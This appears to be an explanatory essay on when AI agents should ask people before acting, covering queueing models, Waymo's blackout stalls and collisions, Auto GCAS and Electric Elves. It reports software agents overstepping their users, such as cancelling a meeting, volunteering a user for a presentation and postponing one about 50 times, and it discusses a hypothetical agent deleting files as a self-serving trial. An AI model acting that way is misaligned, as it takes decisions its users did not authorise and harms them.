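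In each period, an agent can search the records or get on with work that doesn't depend on the requirement, such as comparing suppliers' prices, but not both. It can also send the manager a question, which takes none of its time. The question stays open until she answers it or the agent withdraws it because a search has succeeded. The manager is free with probability *a* in each period and answers at most one question when she is. There is a penalty for every period in which a task is unfinished, every search, every question sent and every answer given. The aim is to minimize the expected total penalty.

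### How long to keep searching

A failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the requirement isn't in the records. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain it, and let α be the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*).

The denominator is the probability that all *k* searches fail, either because the requirement isn't there or because every search missed it. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the chances for the next five are 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%. After five failures, the probability that the records contain the requirement has fallen from 60% to about 4%.

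Suppose an agent has finished its other work and sent its question, and the manager is busy. Another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a search, η the cost of the manager's time in answering, and *w* the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves her the trouble of answering and saves the agent an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If η and *w* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, success is worth 3, so the agent should keep searching while the chance of success is above 3.3%. In the series above, it stops after five failures.

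How soon the agent should ask depends on how much an interruption costs. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with these numbers, it should ask at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

### Why a busy agent should often ask sooner

One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off its question, since it has no need to sit idle. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be right. Take an agent for which a single search settles whether the requirement is in the records, which it is half the time. Let a search cost 0.1 and everything else cost 1, and let the manager be free in half of all periods. The expected total costs are:

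| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if she is busy |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The first figure includes 0.1 for the search and 1 for the period it takes. Half the time the search fails, which adds 1 for notifying the manager, 2 for an average wait of two periods, and 1 for her answer. The total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1.

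An agent with nothing else to do would sit idle while waiting for an answer, so it may as well search first. An agent with other work can do that work while it waits for the manager, whereas searching would take time away from it. In the example, the extra work raises the probability from 50% to 75% that the manager has to answer, but asking first still costs the busy agent's side slightly less overall than searching first. The saving would be larger if the records were less likely to hold the answer. With these costs, the extra work changes the best first move only when *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. Below that range both agents should ask first, and above it both should search first.

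It also matters that the agent can withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching as soon as it asked, the busy agent would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. It would then interrupt the manager less often, but the firm would be worse off. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses somebody's time.

### Why the questions can't be ranked one by one

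The best question for the manager to take next depends on which other questions are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the manager won't always choose correctly by scoring each question on its urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone, then taking the highest score first.

Their example has three tasks and a manager who is always free but answers only one question per period. Each period of delay costs 4 for Task A, 1 for Task B and 0.5 for Task C. A search has a 75% chance of settling Task A and a 10% chance of settling Task B, but only the manager can settle Task C. The agents have no other work, and searches, notifications and answers cost very little.

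| Tasks waiting | Total cost if she answers A first | If she answers B first | If she answers C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, because it is urgent and B loses little by waiting a period. Once C joins the queue, she should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent will probably find its answer by searching while she answers B, which leaves her only C. If she answered A first, B's agent would probably search and fail, and she would still have both B and C to answer.

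An exact solution has to consider every combination of states the tasks could be in, which soon becomes impractical as tasks are added. Wang and colleagues instead propose a *pairwise* policy. It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if no other task needed the manager, *V*ᵢ, and of each pair of tasks sharing her, *V*ᵢⱼ. The difference, *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ, is the extra cost of sharing her between those two tasks. Adding the single-task costs and the extra costs for every pair gives an estimate for the whole group. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

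The loss from making one agent wait while the manager answers the other is easy to calculate when both agents have finished everything else and only she can help them. Suppose one agent loses 4 units of value per period of delay, the other loses 1, and the manager is free half the time. She should first answer the agent that loses 4. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, for a loss of 2 units.

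In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy cost 0.07% more than the best possible policy on average, and 1.87% more at worst. It saved an average of 18% compared with agents that always asked without searching, and 29% compared with agents that searched once before asking. Most of that saving came from weighing searches against questions, since a version that did this for each task but ignored the sharing cost only 1.24% more than the best possible policy. Sharing mattered more in larger groups, with the pairwise policy's saving over that version growing from 2.3% for four tasks to 12.1% for 48.

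Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out the purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted manager. When the manager was free a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% on average compared with the version that ignored sharing. Its agents asked her 3.0 questions per group instead of 4.0. The saving varied greatly between the ten groups, mostly because of when she was free, but the average was close to the predicted 9.4%. When she was always free and searches were expensive, the two policies behaved identically.

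The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, so it covers only availability. A real manager with six questions waiting may hurry and answer wrongly, and the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study were less likely to accept each reminder the more of them they received. The model also has no deadline. It treats each period of delay as equally bad, whereas the design firm's drive fills up at a particular moment. The controller also has to know how often the manager is free. In the worst case, underestimating this by 0.2 raised the pairwise policy's cost to 10% above the optimum.

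### How quickly an answer loses its value

An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer may have to undo some of that work when the answer arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a late answer still helps. They gave agents 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that a fully informed agent needed, whether or not the agent had noticed that it was missing. For comparison, some agents had the full instructions from the start and others never received the missing piece. The experiment covered four models with three attempts at each task, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

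The researchers distinguished several kinds of missing information. *Goal* information is about what the user wants the agent to produce, and *input* information is about which data the agent should use. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded in two tests, one of using online tools and one of repairing software.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
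|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

With online tools, learning the goal at the 10% mark was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By the 30% mark most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% there was none left. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stayed useful until about halfway. That is a generous reading, because receiving it at the halfway mark beat receiving no answer by only three percentage points, or about one case in 28.

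They explain the pattern with a bound. Let *V*(0) be the value of having the information at the start, and let *C*(*t*) be the share of the actions taken by time *t* that depend on it. The value of an answer at time *t* is then at most

*V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

because the agent can't take those actions back. Knowing the goal from the start raised success with online tools by 40 percentage points. If three-quarters of an agent's actions so far depended on the goal, an answer could add at most 10 points, which is what it added at the 30% mark. A goal shapes nearly everything an agent does from the first step, while a data source affects only the steps that use the data.

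The bound fits some kinds of work better than others. An agent can rewrite a function after a late answer, but it can't unsend an email. In software repair, learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. In a third test, which simulated office work, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, and even fully informed agents seldom succeeded. Most of the figures don't support Gulati and colleagues' further claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. In software repair, late information about goals and inputs always beat none. With online tools, the only clear drop came from information about inputs at the 90% mark, and it amounted to about two cases in 28.

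These results mean that an agent's own speed can set the deadline for an answer. The tasks with online tools took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after the first action or two, perhaps a few seconds into the run and sooner than any office manager would reply. The agents in the experiment kept working until the information arrived, but a real agent could ask and then pause, which would delay the task but preserve the answer's value. Wang and colleagues' advice to get on with other work applies only to work that doesn't depend on the answer, and an agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce has very little such work.

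If an agent doesn't notice until almost halfway through a task that it needs to ask about its goal, even an instant reply may come too late. Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask in 300 sessions of the simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may well ask earlier.

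### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Hundreds of them sent questions to the same small group of people that day.

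A Waymo car drives itself, but when it is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who gives advice without driving the car. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days after the power cut, explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they should go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road.

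The fullest account comes from Waymo (2026), in a filing of 30 January to California's public utilities regulator. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and the remote assistants took longer to reply. Because the cars wait until someone deals with their request, some of them stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and worked harder to park the cars or call them back.

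Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 of its cars drove there that day, so some must have stopped repeatedly, although the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, described the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

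City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that a state law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

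### Where the time went

Axios reported that, in the first days after the power cut, outside experts suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo has consistently blamed a backlog of requests instead. If Waymo is right, the cars spent nearly all of the extra wait in a queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that a message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. A faster connection would have made no noticeable difference to a car that was waiting several minutes for an assistant to become free.

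Waymo also disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is enough, because it depends on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, found that none would disclose that frequency. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to reveal how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

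A queue like this can grow quickly once demand exceeds what the staff can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 70 assistants can handle two requests a minute, or 140 in total, and that the fleet normally sends 100, which leaves the assistants time to spare. If demand rises to 160, only 14% above capacity, they fall behind by 20 requests a minute, even though each assistant still works as fast as before. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request takes nearly three minutes to reach an assistant.

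Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of staff would explain. He also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Answering the question from the front car could then free several cars behind it, but a system that treats every car as independent can't take this into account, just as scoring each question separately failed in Wang and colleagues' example.

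### When many agents meet the same surprise

Companies can plan for a steady flow of unrelated questions. Suppose 800 cars each have a 5% chance of needing help in a given minute, for unrelated reasons. On average 40 will need help, and the number will rarely exceed 60, so a team that can handle 60 requests a minute will almost always keep up. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask. If each car's chance rises to 50%, about 400 will need help in the same minute. Companies could not predict this from records of ordinary days.

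The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose the design firm runs five agents, and the hosting provider changes how its passwords work. All five agents lose access and write to the office manager within minutes. She is busier than usual because her colleagues are locked out too. If her chance of being free in a given half-hour falls from 20% to 10%, the first question has a 41% chance of a reply within five half-hours, and the second has an 8% chance. An estimate based on her availability in a normal week would be much too optimistic.

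When the agents all lack the same fact, one answer may be enough for all of them. If someone groups the five messages into one, every agent has the 41% chance of getting its answer that only the first would otherwise have. Waymo says it can now do something similar by marking an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. But one message can cover only what the cars have in common, such as the lights being out across a district. Each car still has to judge whether its own intersection is clear.

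Waymo could also have its cars ask less. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often manage dark signals on their own, though Waymo doesn't report how many of those crossings involved a confirmation. Data on how often an assistant's reply changed what the car would have done would show whether the cars ask too much. If the reply was nearly always "go ahead", most of the questions did little except delay the few that mattered. Hiring more assistants would also shorten the queue, but a quick reply can still be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

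How much a slow reply matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An office agent can leave a folder alone for an hour or two without doing harm. A car that waits in the middle of an intersection blocks everyone behind it, so Waymo's cars caused much of the trouble by waiting. This may also have lengthened the queue of requests for help, since stationary cars create congestion in which other cars get stuck. Several companies told Markey's office that they often design their cars to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with a remote assistant in time. A car at the kerb can wait much longer for an answer, if it can get there without asking for help.

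## What should happen when there is no time to ask?

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old pupil near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road in front of the Waymo. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself. A remote assistant in Michigan acted only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

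At 17 mph, the car was covering 7.6 metres a second. If it had sent a question and waited ten seconds for the reply, it would have travelled 76 metres. Even an instant answer from the assistant would have come too late, because with Waymo's typical delay of 150 milliseconds each way, the car would have travelled 2.3 metres before the reply arrived.

According to a Waymo statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, slowing down took about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. Waiting for the instant reply would have used up more than half of that distance, and the car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph.

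### How fast people can take over

People can respond faster if they are already at the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers of automated cars had to take back control. The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, and it fell to 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision due within eight seconds. Even in 2.25 seconds, a car going 17 mph would travel 17 metres before the driver took over.

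When there was little urgency, drivers took 3.95 seconds on average. The slowest group averaged almost 20 seconds, but those drivers had a 60-second countdown. People evidently take longer when they can, so how long someone takes to answer a routine question is a poor guide to how fast they would react in an emergency.

Distraction and practice also affect how quickly drivers take over. Drivers holding a phone or another device averaged 3.61 seconds, compared with 2.54 for the rest. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. Estimates of how much an alert helps vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that a request to take over saved 0.58 seconds on average, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction in take-over time.

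Almost all the studies in the larger analysis used driving simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also caution that the take-over times are averages and that individual drivers may take much longer. The analysis measured how soon drivers acted but not how well, so a driver who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane would still have a good take-over time.

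### Acting only when the pilot no longer can

Some fighter aircraft carry a system designed to take over when the pilot can't respond. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the jet kept falling. It was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed away by itself.

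The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. It works in four steps:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If the path leads into the ground, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs steeply.
4. Once the aircraft is safe, it returns control to the pilot.

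The system waits as long as it can before the third step. A test pilot who helped develop it told Aviation Today (2018) that an alert pilot could prevent a crash only until about 1.5 seconds before impact. If the pilot hasn't reacted by then, the system can assume that he is unable to. In an office, silence is much weaker evidence that someone is unable to react, because the manager may just be on the phone.

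The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains why preventing collisions comes last. If the system can't verify its sensor readings, it does nothing, because it might otherwise steer a safe aircraft into the ground. It also has to leave the pilot alone unless a crash is imminent, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

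Needless interventions can be common. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested a NASA version of the system that gave 98.5% protection in simulated conditions. When checked against data from more than 8,000 real flights, that version would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of flights around terminal areas.

The F-16 system has a good record. Before the Air Force installed it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic climbs on 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory later credited it with saving 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020. Boeing was not persuaded that airliners needed such a system, and told Aviation Today that it preferred pilots to stay in full control. An airliner normally has two pilots and makes no violent turns, so it presumably has less need to act without them.

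Auto GCAS combines three substitutes for a live answer. The climb is a standing instruction, because people decided beforehand what the aircraft should do. The climb is also a holding action that keeps everyone safe until the pilot can respond. Finally, the system uses a *timed handover*, in which it waits for the pilot, acts if no response comes, and then hands control back.

### How long to wait for a reply

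In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California let software agents manage its members' meetings through a system called Electric Elves. Each agent's jobs included telling colleagues whether its user would arrive on time. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong.

At first, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for a reply while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which the agent decided for itself. Once, when the five minutes ran out, an agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

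The five-minute limit ignored where the user was. Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Like the earlier formula for the office manager's availability, the model assumes a constant chance of a reply. If the average reply time is τ, the chance of a reply within *t* minutes is then

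1 − exp(−*t*/τ).

With a five-minute limit, this gives a 63% chance of a reply from a user at her desk and an 8% chance from one with a handheld device. For a decision about a presentation, the chance is about 0.2%. The agent therefore had to make nearly all of those decisions itself, although it was often much worse at them than its user.

The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a plan that could change with the situation. They write H for leaving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means that the agent asks, waits up to five minutes, and decides if no answer comes.

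To compare plans, the agent needs to know how good each party's decisions are, how soon the user is likely to reply, and what waiting costs. Let *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ be the value of a decision by the human and by the agent, *P*(*t*) the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having no decision until then. If the agent takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value of asking is

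∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)(*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + (probability of no reply by *T*) × (*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)).

The first part covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

Suppose a user's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 1, and the user takes five minutes on average to reply. The chance of a reply is about 20% a minute, so each minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The agent should keep waiting if a minute's delay does less harm than that and decide immediately if it does more. If neither the harm nor the chance of a reply ever changes, an agent that was right to start waiting should wait until the user replies. A time limit makes sense when either changes, as when colleagues arrive in the meeting room and every minute starts to waste their time.

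At that point, the agent may be able to buy more time. Suppose that waiting costs 4 a minute once the meeting should have started. The agent can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes for a cost of 2, which reduces the cost of waiting to 0.1 a minute until the new time. If the user still hasn't replied by then, the agent decides. The expected values are:

| Average time to reply | Agent decides now | Agent keeps colleagues waiting | Agent postpones once, then decides |
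|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | 9 | 8.0 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | −10 | 7.1 |
| 1 hour | 1 | −230 | −0.3 |

Postponing is by far the best choice when the user replies in about five minutes. It is unnecessary if they reply almost immediately and of little use if they probably won't reply even with the extra 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model.

The redesigned agents also accounted for how annoying repeated delays were, and they could not postpone the same meeting four times. Over seven months, the system monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the agents made at least half of the postponements on their own. The researchers report that the new method consistently led to sensible decisions, but they were judging their own system, which served a group of about ten people. The model also treats any reply from a user as correct.

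At the design firm, the agent could wait for the office manager's reply until its real deadline of half past two. If she hadn't replied by then, it could start copying the campaign folder to the spare disk, check the copy, and then remove the original to free up space. The contractor's script might fail to find the folder, but the files would survive, and the manager could have them moved back when she returned.

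### Instructions given in advance

That plan assumes that the agent has permission to move the folder. The office manager could have given that permission the week before, as a standing instruction, which would have let her decide without a deadline and consult the contractor first. But she would have had to imagine the situation in advance, and her instruction may be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

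Users of Electric Elves could give such instructions as rules. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Users could also require the agent to leave the decision to them in certain situations, such as when they were in the office at the time of a meeting.

If rules forbid every action available in a situation, the agent has to avoid getting into that situation, which can limit what it may do long beforehand. Suppose the office manager has said that the agent must never delete the only copy of a client's files and must never let the shared drive fill up. If the agent uses the spare disk for something else on Monday, it may have no permitted way to free up space on Thursday. So it has to keep the spare disk clear on Monday. The algorithm in Scerri and colleagues works backwards from forbidden situations in this way.

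A useful standing instruction for the design firm might read:

> If the shared drive is about to fill up and you can't reach me, move the largest folder that nobody has opened for a year to the spare disk. Never delete the only copy of anything. Within an hour, tell me what you moved. This applies until the end of June.

An instruction given in advance sets out when the agent may act alone, what it may do and when the permission ends. But the agent still has to recognise when the instruction applies. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo car that tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a Californian freeway so that debris could be cleared. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in such a traffic break, police cars zigzag across the lanes with their lights on to hold everyone back. An instruction to stay behind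 a police roadblock would not have helped if the car didn't recognise the traffic break as a roadblock.

### Is stopping always safe?

If no instruction applies, the obvious temporary action is to stop. The NTSB notes that a car with Waymo's level of automation should be able to make a safe stop without human help. But the stalled cars in San Francisco showed that whether a stop is safe depends on who else needs the road.

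In the early hours of 1 March 2026, emergency crews responded to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A commander quoted by The Austin Chronicle said a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video showing the car sideways, partway through a U-turn.

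A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He needed about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

The ambulance took another route. Local officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the incident did not significantly hinder the response. But on a street with no other route, the same stop could have kept a seriously injured person waiting for several minutes.

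Emergency crews have had similar trouble elsewhere. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way after a fatal gas explosion. In July 2026, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

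A good holding action is one the agent can keep up, without seriously harming anyone, until a reply comes. An F-16 can't stop in the air, so it has to climb. In Santa Monica, braking was right because the person in danger was in front of the car. In Austin, the car needed to get out of the way, perhaps by stopping at the kerb before turning, though the video doesn't show whether there was room.

Stopping can also do harm in an office. If the design firm's agent pauses halfway through moving the campaign folder, the quarterly report may run on half the files without anyone noticing. It would be safer to copy the whole folder and leave the original in place until the copy is complete.

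### Testing a claim of urgency

After something has gone wrong, it is easy to say that there was no time to ask. A reviewer can test the claim with three questions:

- Was the situation foreseeable?
- Did the agent's own earlier steps create the deadline?
- Was there a holding action that would have left time for a reply?

A child running out from behind a car was a foreseeable danger at the scene of the Santa Monica collision, even though nobody could have predicted that this particular girl would do so. NHTSA (2026) notes that the collision happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

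By a rough calculation, the same braking would have stopped a car doing 15 mph just before it reached the girl. Braking with the same force over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph took off 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. This doesn't prove that driving at 15 mph would have prevented the collision, because the figures are Waymo's own and are rounded, and a slower car would have met the girl at a slightly different point. But Waymo could have asked schools or road-safety experts months earlier how fast a car should pass a school when parents are dropping off their children.

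The test gives different results in the other cases:

| Case | Foreseeable? | Did the agent's earlier steps create the deadline? | Holding action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in Santa Monica | Yes, though not this particular child | Partly, through the car's speed | Braking, which the car used |
| Unconscious F-16 pilot | Yes, and engineers had prepared for it | No | Climbing, which the aircraft used |
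| Ambulance in Austin | Probably, since police often close roads | Partly, by starting a U-turn there | Possibly stopping at the kerb |
| Cancelled research meeting | Yes | No, the researchers had set the five-minute limit | Postponing the meeting |

The Austin case is partly disputed. Officials say the car did not follow emergency traffic enforcement, while Waymo says it was turning round because it had found the road blocked, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

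If the situation was foreseeable, somebody should have obtained a standing instruction beforehand, even if the agent was right not to ask once the situation arose. If the agent created the deadline itself, it should have asked before doing so. Suppose the design firm's agent starts copying a large video to the shared drive at ten to four, then says that it must delete the campaign folder before the drive fills up at four. It had time to ask before it started copying. It can also stop the copy as a holding action.

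If an agent could have taken a harmless holding action, urgency is a poor excuse for doing anything riskier. With the research meeting, the agent could have postponed it and asked again. Postponing would have been a nuisance, but a smaller one than wrongly cancelling the meeting.

### Why urgency does not justify a trial

Suppose it is two minutes to four and the office manager hasn't replied. The agent can either delete the campaign folder or let the drive fill up, which would cost the firm 50 in lost work. Having no time to ask doesn't change the 10% chance that deleting the folder would cost the firm 1,000, so the expected loss from deletion is 100. The agent should therefore let the drive fill up.

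Now suppose the agent also wants to find out whether anything uses the folder, because it will have to deal with similar folders next month. If it values that knowledge at 60, the net loss from deletion seems to be only 40, and it deletes the folder. The emergency doesn't justify this trial, because the agent doesn't need to know about next month's folders by four o'clock and could ask the contractor tomorrow.

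If a full drive would cost the firm 500, deleting the folder would be the lesser harm, as long as the firm hadn't forbidden it. The agent's reason for deleting it would be that deletion prevents more damage than it is likely to cause, and that reason would hold even if the agent could never find out what happened afterwards.

A trial is also less useful in an emergency, because its result usually comes too late. If the quarterly report fails next month, the agent can't go back to two minutes to four and choose differently. The F-16's designers experimented on test flights, so the system doesn't have to test whether a climb will work when the pilot has seconds to live. The design firm could similarly test a move to the spare disk on a quiet afternoon, with the contractor there to see whether his script still runs.

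## What do proofs that asking can replace exploration assume about the person?

The design firm's agent can safely test moving the folder to the spare disk because somebody can move it back. Most theories of trial-and-error learning assume that every mistake can be undone like this, but a few researchers have proved that an agent can learn without that assumption if it has a mentor to ask. The mentor in their proofs always answers immediately and about exactly the right situation. The office manager doesn't, so results that depend on such a mentor may not apply to the firm's agent.

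### Why the usual guarantees fail

Learning theorists judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between its results and those of some standard of comparison. The usual guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, which still allows the total to grow. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million steps. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, as the guarantee requires, but its total number of mistakes has grown tenfold. The total matters more than the rate if any mistake could do irreparable harm.

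A much weaker guarantee is dangerous too. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in any world whose workings a computer could calculate, they eventually do as well as anyone could from wherever they have ended up. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because nobody could do better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about the world, an asymptotically optimal agent will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated.

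The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting some situation, has tried a particular course of action there a few times, and never tries it again.
2. Imagine a second world that has matched the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two worlds.
3. An agent that must do well in both worlds has to try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so the agent tries everything infinitely often.
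4. If one of those things has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving *N* attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which falls towards zero as *N* grows.

The agent can escape only if it never again gets a recognisable chance to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because for an advanced agent in the real world it would mean a huge loss of ability. They assume that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the highest reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring.

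One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

The theorem doesn't apply to every agent that learns, because an agent that weighs the possible gain from a trial against the possible loss may decide to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives half the maximum reward, while another gives nothing but might start giving the maximum at some unknown time. The agent should try the second action early on. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will, and further tries are no longer worthwhile. The agent may miss a large reward, but the theorem shows that an agent that insists on ruling out every such possibility can't expect to survive.

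### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it currently rates highest or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, about either the world or the mentor's habits. Because the amount to learn is limited, the probability of deferring falls to zero. Mentee eventually does at least as well, in expectation, as the mentor would by taking over.

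The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

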